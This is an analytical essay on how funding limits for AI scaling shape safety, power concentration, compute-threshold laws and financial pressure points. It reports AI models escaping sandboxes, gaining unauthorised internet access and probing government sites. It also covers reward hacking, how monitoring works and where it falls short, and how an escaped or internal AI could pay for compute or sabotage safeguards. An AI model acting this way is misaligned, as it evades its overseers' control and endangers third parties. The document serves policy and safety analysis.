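Unlike misuse, which starts with a person who intends harm, loss of control starts with an AI acting in ways its developers and users don't want and can't stop or correct. In most scenarios the cause is misalignment, meaning that training has given the AI goals or habits its developers didn't intend. Concentrated power is a danger even if the AI does exactly what its owners want, because the owners may be so few and so far ahead that nobody can hold them to account.

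It is only partly right that an economic limit makes loss of control less likely because progress is slower, or that it makes concentrated power more likely because fewer people can pay.

### More time for safety research, but less money

The growth path reaches a time horizon of about 110 hours in one year, and the flat path takes about three if algorithms improve more slowly without extra compute. The flat-path developer uses about twice as much compute over those three years as the growth-path developer uses in one, so if both reserve 4 per cent for safety research, the flat-path developer will have put about twice as much compute into it. It could cut the share to just under 2 per cent and still match the growth-path developer's total. Its researchers would also have about three years to think instead of one.

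A cut that deep is quite possible, because safety research rarely brings in money and a company in financial trouble protects the work that does. Independent researchers could lose funding too, since many of their donors hold technology shares. Some safety research also can't be done until the dangerous model exists, so extra years spent on weaker models may help less than the totals imply. The extra years may also never come if the software loop speeds up on a flat budget.

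Fogelson and colleagues suggest a measure that helps to weigh these effects. They multiply the share of tasks on which an AI misbehaves by the harm that one incident could do:

expected harm = ε × r^t

Here ε is the share of tasks on which the AI misbehaves, r is the factor by which the harm per incident grows each year, and t is the time in years. If r is 3 while compute grows quickly, safety researchers would have to cut misbehaviour by 67 per cent a year to keep expected harm constant. If a slowdown lowers r to 1.3, a yearly cut of 23 per cent is enough. That is much easier, but a safety team that has lost most of its staff could still fail to achieve it.

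### Fewer copies, but more use inside the company

When an AI needs more compute to run, fewer copies of it can run at once, so there are fewer chances for something to go wrong and fewer copies that could work together against their owners.

But a developer that can't sell a very expensive AI can still use it for its own research, where one good result may justify the cost. Ord warns that a company could make its best models much more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. Policymakers and the public couldn't try these models, and the shock would be more abrupt when the company released one.

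The best-known incidents of 2026 happened inside developers' own systems, so having fewer paying customers would not have prevented them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox (a closed testing environment) in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) describes how an OpenAI research model still in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September by exploiting a misconfigured DNS resolver, which looks up internet addresses.

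If developers can't afford larger pretraining runs, they will probably look for gains in reinforcement learning instead. An AI trained this way can learn to earn its reward in ways its developers would have forbidden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists this "reward hacking", along with deception and unauthorised access, among the misbehaviours that become more dangerous as models gain abilities.

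Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, so a developer short of revenue has a reason to train for more of it.

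It is less certain that poorer developers would do more reinforcement learning overall. The method needs a lot of inference, and Ord finds that it gains little from extra compute, so a tight budget could limit it as well. The worry about internal use has better support, because those incidents have already happened.

### The price of watching an AI

After the July incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. One known weakness of the method is that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives (Fortune, 2026).

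OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers, so monitoring $10 billion of inference a year would cost about $2 billion. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* cites OpenAI's promise not to pass the cost directly to customers, and argues that the cost will squeeze profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build leading models. It is right about margins, but the 20 per cent is a weaker barrier to entry, because a small company runs less inference and so pays less for monitoring. Fixed costs, such as the engineers who build secure test environments, are harder on small companies.

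The burden of monitoring depends on the budget path. A developer that monitored all its compute would make up for the extra 20 per cent in about seven weeks on the growth path, but would need more than eight months on the flat path. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that 20 per cent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by only about 9 per cent, so a rival that skipped monitoring would gain little. A developer short of money would be tempted to cut monitoring mainly for the savings, and might do so even with no rival close behind.

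### What OpenAI's pauses cost

In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers did smaller tests, and the company wrote that the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI then barred internet access during frontier training.

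OpenAI hasn't published the cost of either pause, but its compute budget gives a rough upper limit. If half of its $50 billion budget for 2026 goes to research and training, that work costs about $68 million a day. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so leaving all that compute idle would have cost about $1.7 billion, less than 4 per cent of the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year. The real loss of compute was probably much smaller, because the pauses covered only some of the work and OpenAI could use the chips for something else. This estimate excludes the engineering work and the longer delay to the largest run.

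Lost sales could cost more. If a new model would add $10 billion to annualized revenue, each month of delay costs about $830 million, and customers who switch to a rival in the meantime may not come back.

OpenAI's sales do not clearly show such a loss. Its revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one. The stall came afterwards. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, took 5.9 per cent of spending through APIs (the connections that let other companies' software use a model), compared with 23.9 per cent for GPT-6 at the same stage. OpenAI may have lost some customers that autumn by holding back GPT-6.1, but the pauses don't seem to be the main cause of the stall. Testers complained that GPT-6.2 was hard to use on complex work, and chief executive Sam Altman admitted on the day of its release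 that OpenAI had more to do to make its models easier to work with.

A developer that pauses loses less ground to its rivals when progress is slow. If the leading time horizon doubles every 130.8 days, a two-week pause leaves the developer about 8 per cent behind. On the flat path, the same pause leaves it only 1 to 3 per cent behind. A company that fears losing the race should therefore find it easier to pause during a slowdown, though its investors may be less patient then.

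Altman seems to have expected that problem. In late September he said OpenAI would not go public this year, because he wanted to make its central decisions without the pressures on a listed company, according to 新智元's *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿* (2026). Private investors were supposed to supply the money instead, but they have been slower to pay than OpenAI hoped. 虎嗅网 reports that the company is preparing to list in the first half of 2027 and expects to burn another $40 billion that year. OpenAI also reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to the coding company Cursor.

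So far, OpenAI has shown that it will delay a product for safety reasons when sales are growing and investors are interested. It held back GPT-6.1 the same week that news of its $30 billion funding round appeared. It has not yet faced the same choice with flat revenue, but it probably will. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

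Money doesn't explain every decision about safety. In August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, although it was growing very fast and could have afforded one. Pausing can also help a company keep its staff. OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman thinks how long these efforts last will depend partly on market pressures and partly on how hard it is to verify alignment.

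### An AI without an owner still needs chips

In some scenarios, an AI escapes from its developer and runs without anyone's consent. Even after copying its weights to another computer, it would need powerful chips and electricity for every hour it ran, and someone would have to pay for them.

Suppose an escaped AI needs 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour per chip, renting them costs about $900 a day. If the AI earns $1,000 a day from online work, it has about $100 left over and needs nine months to save a month's rent for a second set of chips. If it earns $3,000 a day, it needs 13 days. If the work takes ten times as many chips, it loses money in both cases. Expensive inference can therefore stop an escaped AI from funding its spread with honest work, or at least slow it down a lot.

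It offers much less protection against theft. An AI that stole $1 million could pay for its 16 chips for three years. It could also use other people's computers or accounts. In one of the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents found keys that gave software access to data from the US Department of Education. They gathered only public information, according to Condon, but a similar key to a company's cloud account would let an AI run up a bill in the company's name. A person or a government might also give the AI chips in exchange for its help.

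A misaligned AI may not need to escape, because inside its developer's data centre it already has chips that the developer pays for. It could do some work of its own while appearing to do its assigned task, or weaken the safeguards on the next model. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody first has to notice the problem, and the system covers only OpenAI's own infrastructure. An AI could also do serious damage without running for long, for example by deleting a company's records in an afternoon.

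The price of compute is best treated as a limit on how long an AI could operate on its own and how many copies of itself it could run. That limit weakens as inference gets cheaper, and it could weaken suddenly if a financial crisis left many chips idle.

### Who can still pay

When money is short, three kinds of organisation can still train the most expensive models: hyperscalers, one or two specialised developers, and rich states. The hyperscalers' spare cash is shrinking. Of the two leading developers, Anthropic looks financially safer, since OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding, according to Landymore. A compute budget of $50 billion a year is about 5 per cent of American defence spending but well over half of Britain's, so very few governments could pay for it alone.

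A small group like this could charge high prices, refuse customers it disliked, or keep its best AI for itself. The most serious danger is political, because a ruler who can replace thousands of officials and soldiers with AI depends much less on people's willingness to obey.

An economic limit delays that kind of replacement. Suppose a government wants AI to do the work of 100,000 officials, each working 2,000 hours a year. The AI would cost $24 billion a year at $120 an hour, or $1 billion at $5 an hour. The government could afford to watch a few hundred opponents at either price, so early abuses of power would probably be narrow and secret, like the early misuse by spy agencies.

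An economic limit can also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. Suppose a leader has 100 times as much training compute as a small developer with equally good algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that the leader's time horizon is about eight times as long as the small developer's. If the leader follows the growth path for three years while the small developer's budget stays flat, the ratio grows to about 37. If both budgets stay flat, it remains at about eight.

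### Does the gap between cheap and expensive AI close?

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the answer depends on how people measure capability. They compare a rich developer, whose spending on training rises every year, with a poor one, whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, but the rich developer's grows faster.

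Let P(C) be a model's performance when it has effective compute C, and suppose more compute never makes P worse. The rich developer's compute grows by a factor b each year and the poor one's by a smaller factor a, both above 1, from the same start C₀. The gap after t years is

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run for every such a and b, and "mighty" otherwise.

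They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek. On an exam, for example, once the rich developer's model nears the highest possible score, the poor developer's model can only catch up. For a measure with no upper limit, provided the growth is regular enough, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which rises only from 2.6 to 3.3 when C rises from a million to a trillion. If performance grows exactly that fast, the gap settles at a constant size. The time horizon grows much faster, as a power of C, so its gap keeps widening.

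Both results can come from the same pair of models. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a stylised example in which both developers start at GPT-4. The expensive model's time horizon doubles every seven months, and the cheap model's follows the same trend at 55 per cent of the speed. Their formula gives the following results.

| Years after the start | Time horizon, expensive model | Time horizon, cheap model | Success on four-hour tasks, expensive model | Success on four-hour tasks, cheap model |
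|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 71% | 28% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99% | 79% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | Nearly 100% | 97% |

After 12 years, someone who only needs four-hour tasks done would hardly notice the difference between the cheap and expensive models, but only the expensive one could take over a project lasting many years. The same thing has happened in chess. The best programs keep getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a supercomputer doesn't help someone who just wants to beat humans.

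Scenario writers should therefore choose the measure based on what the AI will be used for. Many kinds of misuse, such as writing a convincing phishing message, need only a fixed level of ability. Cheap models will eventually reach that level, and the ability will spread. Scientific research may have no such level, so the richest developers could stay ahead as long as they outspend everyone else.

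Power often depends on rank, which the theorems do not cover. If a government contract goes to the best model, a developer with a tiny lead wins the whole contract. Two armies whose AI systems both score 99 per cent on a test might still be unequal in battle if one side's system reacts slightly faster. A narrowing gap in test scores is therefore poor evidence that power is becoming less concentrated.

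The proofs also concern the long run, and a gap that eventually closes usually widens first. In the example, the gap on four-hour tasks is 43 percentage points after four years, which is enough time for someone to exploit it. Leading developers may keep their best methods secret, which would make cheap models catch up more slowly. The theorems assume that the rich developer's compute keeps growing faster, but Fogelson and colleagues accept that it may not if revenue falls short.

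The effect on safety depends on whether the worst model or the average one matters more. The worst matters more if a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, and in that case the spread of strong models is alarming. But if many well-behaved AIs can contain a bad one, the average matters more, and a wide spread may protect people. If only three developers can afford to keep scaling, there are fewer models to check, but the safety of each one matters more.

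### Unequal access by price

A gap can also open between users of the same model. Ord notes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version that used the most inference, and that someone might spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple task. He concludes that people no longer all receive roughly the same AI.

Suppose a drug company can spend $1 million on inference to answer a question and a university laboratory can spend $10,000. The waiting-time formula implies that the laboratory could afford the same work after about two to four years, and the company could have patented the result by then. In a lawsuit or an election campaign, the side with less money can't wait for the price to fall.

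Access depends on more than money. OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first, which gives those partners an advantage that others can't buy. The companies have a good safety reason, since defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the model, but this practice also lets a company choose who is ahead.

Expensive inference could weaken the largest developers in another way. Ord points out that AI, like ordinary software, has cost a lot to develop and little to supply to one more customer, which favours a few giant companies. If most of the cost moves to running the model, size matters less and smaller companies may be able to compete in selling AI, though they would still need a good model to start with.

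### Chinese open-weight developers

The main alternative to buying from a few American companies is to download an open-weight model. The strongest of these, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese developers. These models limit how much American companies can charge, because customers can often switch if the price is too high. Lower prices also reduce the revenue that pays for the next American model, so the Chinese developers may help cause the economic limit on scaling as well as soften its effects.

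A funding squeeze in the United States would not necessarily reach Chinese developers. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Alibaba can pay for its Qwen models with money from its other businesses. If American developers stayed on the flat path, a Chinese developer with a tenth of their compute could catch up in about three and a half years by increasing its compute 2.5-fold a year. It would need money and chips to do so, and American export controls restrict its supply of chips. Fogelson and colleagues expect such controls only to delay a country whose chips and algorithms keep improving, when progress is judged on measures with an upper limit.

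But Chinese developers have money problems too. A company that releases its model's weights lets other firms sell access to it, so it may struggle to recover the cost of training. If investors lost interest, the company might keep its next model closed or ask the Chinese government for support, and the government might want something in return. The world would then depend even more on the few organisations that could still pay for training. American companies might replace some of the missing open models. Forlini reports that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, this month.

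Competition with China also weakens the claim that an economic limit provides more time. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. A government that thinks this way could use public money to make up for a shortage of private money. Its AI programme would then answer to the military or the president's office, and outsiders might learn less about it than about a listed company's.

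### If funding collapses

In a funding collapse, unlike on the flat path, lenders refuse to renew loans and some companies can't pay for compute they already ordered. Progress on the largest models could stop for a year or more, and ownership of the industry could change within months.

The chips would mostly keep running, because a one-gigawatt data centre that cost $38 billion to build needs only $0.9 billion a year to operate. If everything in it wears out after five years, the owner has to earn $8.5 billion a year to break even, before interest. If the owner goes bankrupt and someone buys the site for a quarter of its cost, the new owner breaks even at $2.8 billion a year and can charge a third as much rent. Other data centres then have to lower their prices, and some of their owners go bankrupt too.

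Low chip rents would help universities, small companies and independent safety researchers, but they would also help criminals and make it easier for an escaped AI to pay for its own computing. If the 16 chips in the earlier example rented for a third of the price, they would cost $300 a day. An AI that earned $1,000 a day could then save a month's rent for a second set in about 13 days instead of nine months.

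Ownership would probably become more concentrated even as access became cheaper. Only companies and states with cash can buy gigawatt data centres in a crisis, so Google, Microsoft or a sovereign wealth fund might buy several at once. They could also hire the best researchers from failed developers. A year later, a large buyer with cheap chips and a bigger research team could start training runs that nobody else could match.

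A failing developer is also a safety risk. It might release a model early to raise cash, dismiss the people who monitor its AI, or let its computer security lapse. Its model weights would be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want the highest price for them, whatever the buyer planned to do with them. A government might step in to protect the banks, keep a service its agencies use running, or prevent a sale to a rival country. A rescue could keep the safety staff in place, but a full takeover would give the government control of the strongest AI as well as the police and the army.

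The telecoms crash after 2000 is a useful precedent. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books and $12 billion of debt. Its network kept operating, and in 2003 a company owned by the Singaporean state bought 61.5 per cent of the business for $250 million. A Hong Kong company had planned to join the purchase but withdrew during an American security review. Capacity became very cheap, which benefited later internet companies.

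AI could follow the same course, with bankrupt builders, cheap capacity, a few rich buyers and a government that decides who may buy. But fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can make an old cable carry far more data by replacing the equipment at its ends. They can't upgrade a chip this way. If new chips give 30 per cent more compute per dollar each year, a three-year-old chip is worth less than half its original price even if it still works perfectly. Cheap capacity from an AI crash would therefore run out within several years unless someone paid for new chips.

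Much of the fibre also lay unused because the expected customers never came, whereas most AI chips were busy until this autumn. That makes a collapse less likely and would speed up the recovery from one. The other important difference is that model weights, unlike cables, can be copied, so a failing AI company could sell its weights to one buyer while a departing employee took a copy to another.

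## Choosing rules and pressure points that still work

Outsiders can influence an AI developer through laws, or by controlling money, chips or contracts that it needs. When money is short, people who can withhold it gain influence, but laws that identify dangerous AI by the size of its training run may miss more dangerous systems. Influence also helps only if the people who have it want safer AI, and many of them mainly want to get their money back, sell chips or win elections.

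### What the laws count

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI with "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. A model below that threshold can also qualify if technical tests show that it has equally strong capabilities or if the European Commission designates it, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*.

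California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, use a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Both count later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The strictest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), this figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory with few sales of its own still meets the revenue test if it belongs to a company as large as Google.

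New York's original test used spending instead of revenue, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million in total. The difference matters when money is short, because a start-up that spends $1 billion of investors' money on training and sells nothing would be covered by the spending test but not the revenue test. The revenue test also takes effect late. A company whose sales rise from $200 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 becomes a large developer only in 2029. If its sales fall below $500 million in a slump, it stops being covered a year later, even if it still has dangerous models.

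A fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to reach every year. At the March 2026 rent for an H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed, 10^25 operations cost about $16.5 million and 10^26 about $165 million. If chips become 1.3 times cheaper each year, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations will cost $7.5 million after three years, so more developers will cross it even if the leaders' budgets stay flat. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

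A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, but the right direction depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, it should rise with the largest training runs, which would grow slowly on the flat path. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall, because better algorithms reach that level with fewer operations. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations after three years. That is a good reason not to raise the European threshold during a slowdown.

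The stated purpose of these laws is safety, but the officials who enforce them also want investment and predictable rules. The laws' penalties may be too small to matter. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI spends about $1 million on research and training compute every 21 minutes.

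### A small model at a hundred times the usual inference

Suppose a developer spends about $8 million to train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold. A typical task costs $0.50 of inference, but a customer spends $50 on each task, 100 times as much.

Ord cites an estimate that a hundredfold increase in inference has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 9 to 100. The model would therefore perform as if its training had taken between 4.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 operations. The low end is well above the European threshold, and the high end is five times the American one.

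In Europe, regulators wouldn't presume that this model carries systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model. Under California and New York law, the developer hasn't trained a frontier model, so its revenue makes no difference. New York's law doesn't cover the customer either, because companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

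The gap in the law matters most for a small number of valuable tasks. A criminal gang could pay $50,000 for a thousand tasks at $50 each, but a million would cost $50 million.

If a developer uses a model's expensive answers to train its next model, the compute used to generate them counts towards the EU's compute threshold. But Ord points out that the EU rules require oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research can stay outside the rules, and high running costs make this more likely.

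Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, creates a similar gap. According to JD Supra, New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, whereas California's does not. A developer short of money has good reason to distil, because the small model is much cheaper to run.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

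Ord doesn't conclude that lawmakers should drop compute thresholds. Models with the most training also benefit from extra inference, so they will probably remain the most capable. Training compute is easier to check than most alternatives. A developer has to budget for it before training starts, so a regulator can find out about a large model before it exists.

An economic limit strengthens this argument at the top of the market. If only a few organisations can pay for the largest runs, a high threshold is an easy way to identify them. The limit weakens the argument lower down, where people who can't afford to train a bigger model will spend more on running a small one.

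Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover the model in the example, but it would also complicate the rules. At current prices, a developer could cross the lower threshold for less than $2 million, so many university projects and small companies might have to comply.

Company-level rules would apply to everything a large developer does, including work on models it never releases. Ord thinks the secrecy of internal models strengthens the case for this approach. But such rules would miss small developers and customers who spend heavily to run somebody else's model.

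Capability tests address the danger most directly. AISI paid $85 for a long hacking run, so a thousand attempts at that price would cost $85,000, which even a small developer could afford. But the tester has to choose an inference budget, and the right one depends on who might misuse the model. Ord notes that European regulators could move to capability thresholds under the existing Act, whereas California's law doesn't allow this. Europe's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account.

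Regulators could also require developers to report the largest inference budgets they use themselves and offer to customers, and require cloud companies to report unusually large jobs. But a customer could avoid a $1 million reporting threshold by splitting the job into 20 orders of $50,000 each. Inference jobs are easier to split than training jobs because the chips don't all have to be in one place.

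If money limits scaling, the best set of rules would keep the training threshold, regulate the few developers above it at the company level, and require tests of smaller models that seem to improve greatly with extra inference.

### Lenders and guarantors

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the planned American data centres would require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year. The hyperscalers' spare cash is shrinking, so much of that money will have to come from outside investors, who can set conditions.

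A lender could, for example, stop paying out a loan if the developer fails an outside security audit. The loan for Anthropic's chips pays out in about 16 stages, so such checks would be easy to add. Lenders have more influence when money limits scaling, because a rejected borrower has fewer alternatives.

Lenders want repayment with interest, so they care about safety when an accident could stop the payments, and much less when the harm would fall on someone else. If a stolen model helped criminals shut down a hospital, Anthropic might still pay its lease without trouble.

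Guarantors have mixed motives too. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom guarantees most of Anthropic's chip debt, profits when Anthropic installs more chips, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares on 20 November. Such a guarantor would probably support better security but oppose a slower pace.

Anthropic has little reason to give in to lenders now. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts another $131 billion that it already had. Together these cover a little under a third of its roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, so lenders may have more influence when later payments fall due. OpenAI, with flat revenue and an unfilled funding round, is more exposed to pressure from lenders now.

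A government that wanted to act through lenders would first have to find out who they are. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the new financing arrangements obscure contingent obligations, which are payments a company owes only if something goes wrong. A guarantor may therefore have a strong interest in a developer without many outsiders knowing it.

### What a stock-market filing reveals

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its main risks. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission sets the rules, and investors can sue over misleading statements. The commission and investors both want accurate information about what the shares are worth, so safety matters to them when an accident could reduce that value.

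About 30 per cent of the 240,000 words in Anthropic's IPO filing of 26 October concern risk, including catastrophes, lost jobs and AI that escapes control (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). But the filing treats these harms as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

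Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the risks to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti complains that its reports describe effort instead of results. The statement would have the same weakness if the company wrote it alone. It would be more useful if an independent auditor could check details such as how often staff overruled the AI and whether they had enough time to do so.

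According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. It also presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this. This weighs against scenarios in which Anthropic stops on its own.

A moderate shortage of money increases disclosure because developers turn to the stock market, where OpenAI is preparing to list next year. A severe shortage could reduce disclosure if investors refuse to buy shares and a private owner or a government takes over the company instead. Disclosure also doesn't forbid anything, so a company can warn about a danger in detail and then carry on.

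### Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders

Shareholders can usually vote out directors who ignore them. Anthropic has five classes of shares, described in its *Form S-1* (2026) and in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
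| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their controlling share, that share follows the public vote.

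This structure protects safety work from shareholders who want higher profits, but it also stops more cautious shareholders from forcing the company to slow down. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and its stated purpose is to help balance profit against the public benefit. Mowshowitz doubts this is enough, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust and it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

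Selling more shares wouldn't reduce the founders' control, because new shares can't dilute their 50.1 per cent. Even if Anthropic ran short of money, new investors could influence it only through the price they were willing to pay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public-benefit duty might lead some investors to discount the stock. A 5 per cent discount on the money it has just raised would have cost it about $6 billion.

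In October the New York City comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, tried this kind of pressure. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that he asked the company to pause its listing until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. But the city's stake was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, or less than 0.001 per cent of Anthropic's value when it listed. Anthropic contacted Levine, and the listing went ahead.

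Officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fit with a stock-market listing (东方财富网, *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度*, 2026). Public pension funds care about returns and the wider economy their members depend on, so safety is partly in their interest. They could have more influence if several large funds jointly refused to buy shares, particularly when other buyers were scarce.

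### The statement against the listing

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the nonprofit had signed the statement.

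The signers wanted different things. They included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. But *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, a leader of a movement that wants faster technological progress. Some presumably objected to the danger and others to Anthropic's power or its influence on regulation. The range of signers attracted attention, but would make it hard for them to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

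The statement had no visible effect on the sale. Anthropic still raised its money, and on the second day its shares closed at $88.91, above the offer price of $83. The company had accepted a lower valuation than first expected, but the whole market had fallen that month. The statement also came out on the day Anthropic planned to set the price, which left investors little time to react.

A similar campaign could do more harm to a developer that was already struggling to raise money. If criticism had driven one $2 billion investor away from OpenAI this autumn, its funding round would have fallen $11 billion short instead of $9 billion. But investors usually leave because they fear losing money, so campaigners would have to persuade them that unsafe AI is also a bad investment. *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* (Johnson, 2026) describes researchers and investors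 who had begun to make that case.

### Insurers

Insurers make more money when their customers have fewer accidents, so they could charge a developer more if it doesn't monitor its AI, or refuse to cover it. This pressure is stronger when money limits scaling, because a developer with little cash can't pay for a large accident itself and its lenders may insist on insurance.

Insurance works best as a pressure point when losses are moderate. An insurer that caps its payout at $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion accident than a $1 billion one, because it would pay the same amount for both. It may also exclude losses that are hard to price, such as harm from AI that escapes control. Insurance could therefore encourage better security against theft and ordinary failures while doing little about the worst outcomes. A government could help by requiring minimum cover,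 though it would probably have to bear the largest losses itself.

### What the Pentagon did as a customer

A large customer can ask for safer AI as a condition of buying it. It can also ask for fewer restrictions, as the US Department of Defense did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

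The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning is worrying for safety because a developer needs some control over its models to correct faults and prevent misuse. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

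The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in supplies that a private company can't switch off during a war. It also cares about reliability, which overlaps with safety, but in this case it used its power against limits on what AI may do.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. It went on to hold the largest stock-market listing on record, so the designation hadn't cut off its funding. A company with weaker finances would have found refusing harder. Suppose a developer earns $9.5 billion a year, including $1 billion from the military, and spends $10 billion. Losing the military contract would triple its annual loss from $500 million to $1.5 billion. An economic limit therefore gives large customers more power, and scenario writers shouldn't assume those customers will use it to push for caution.

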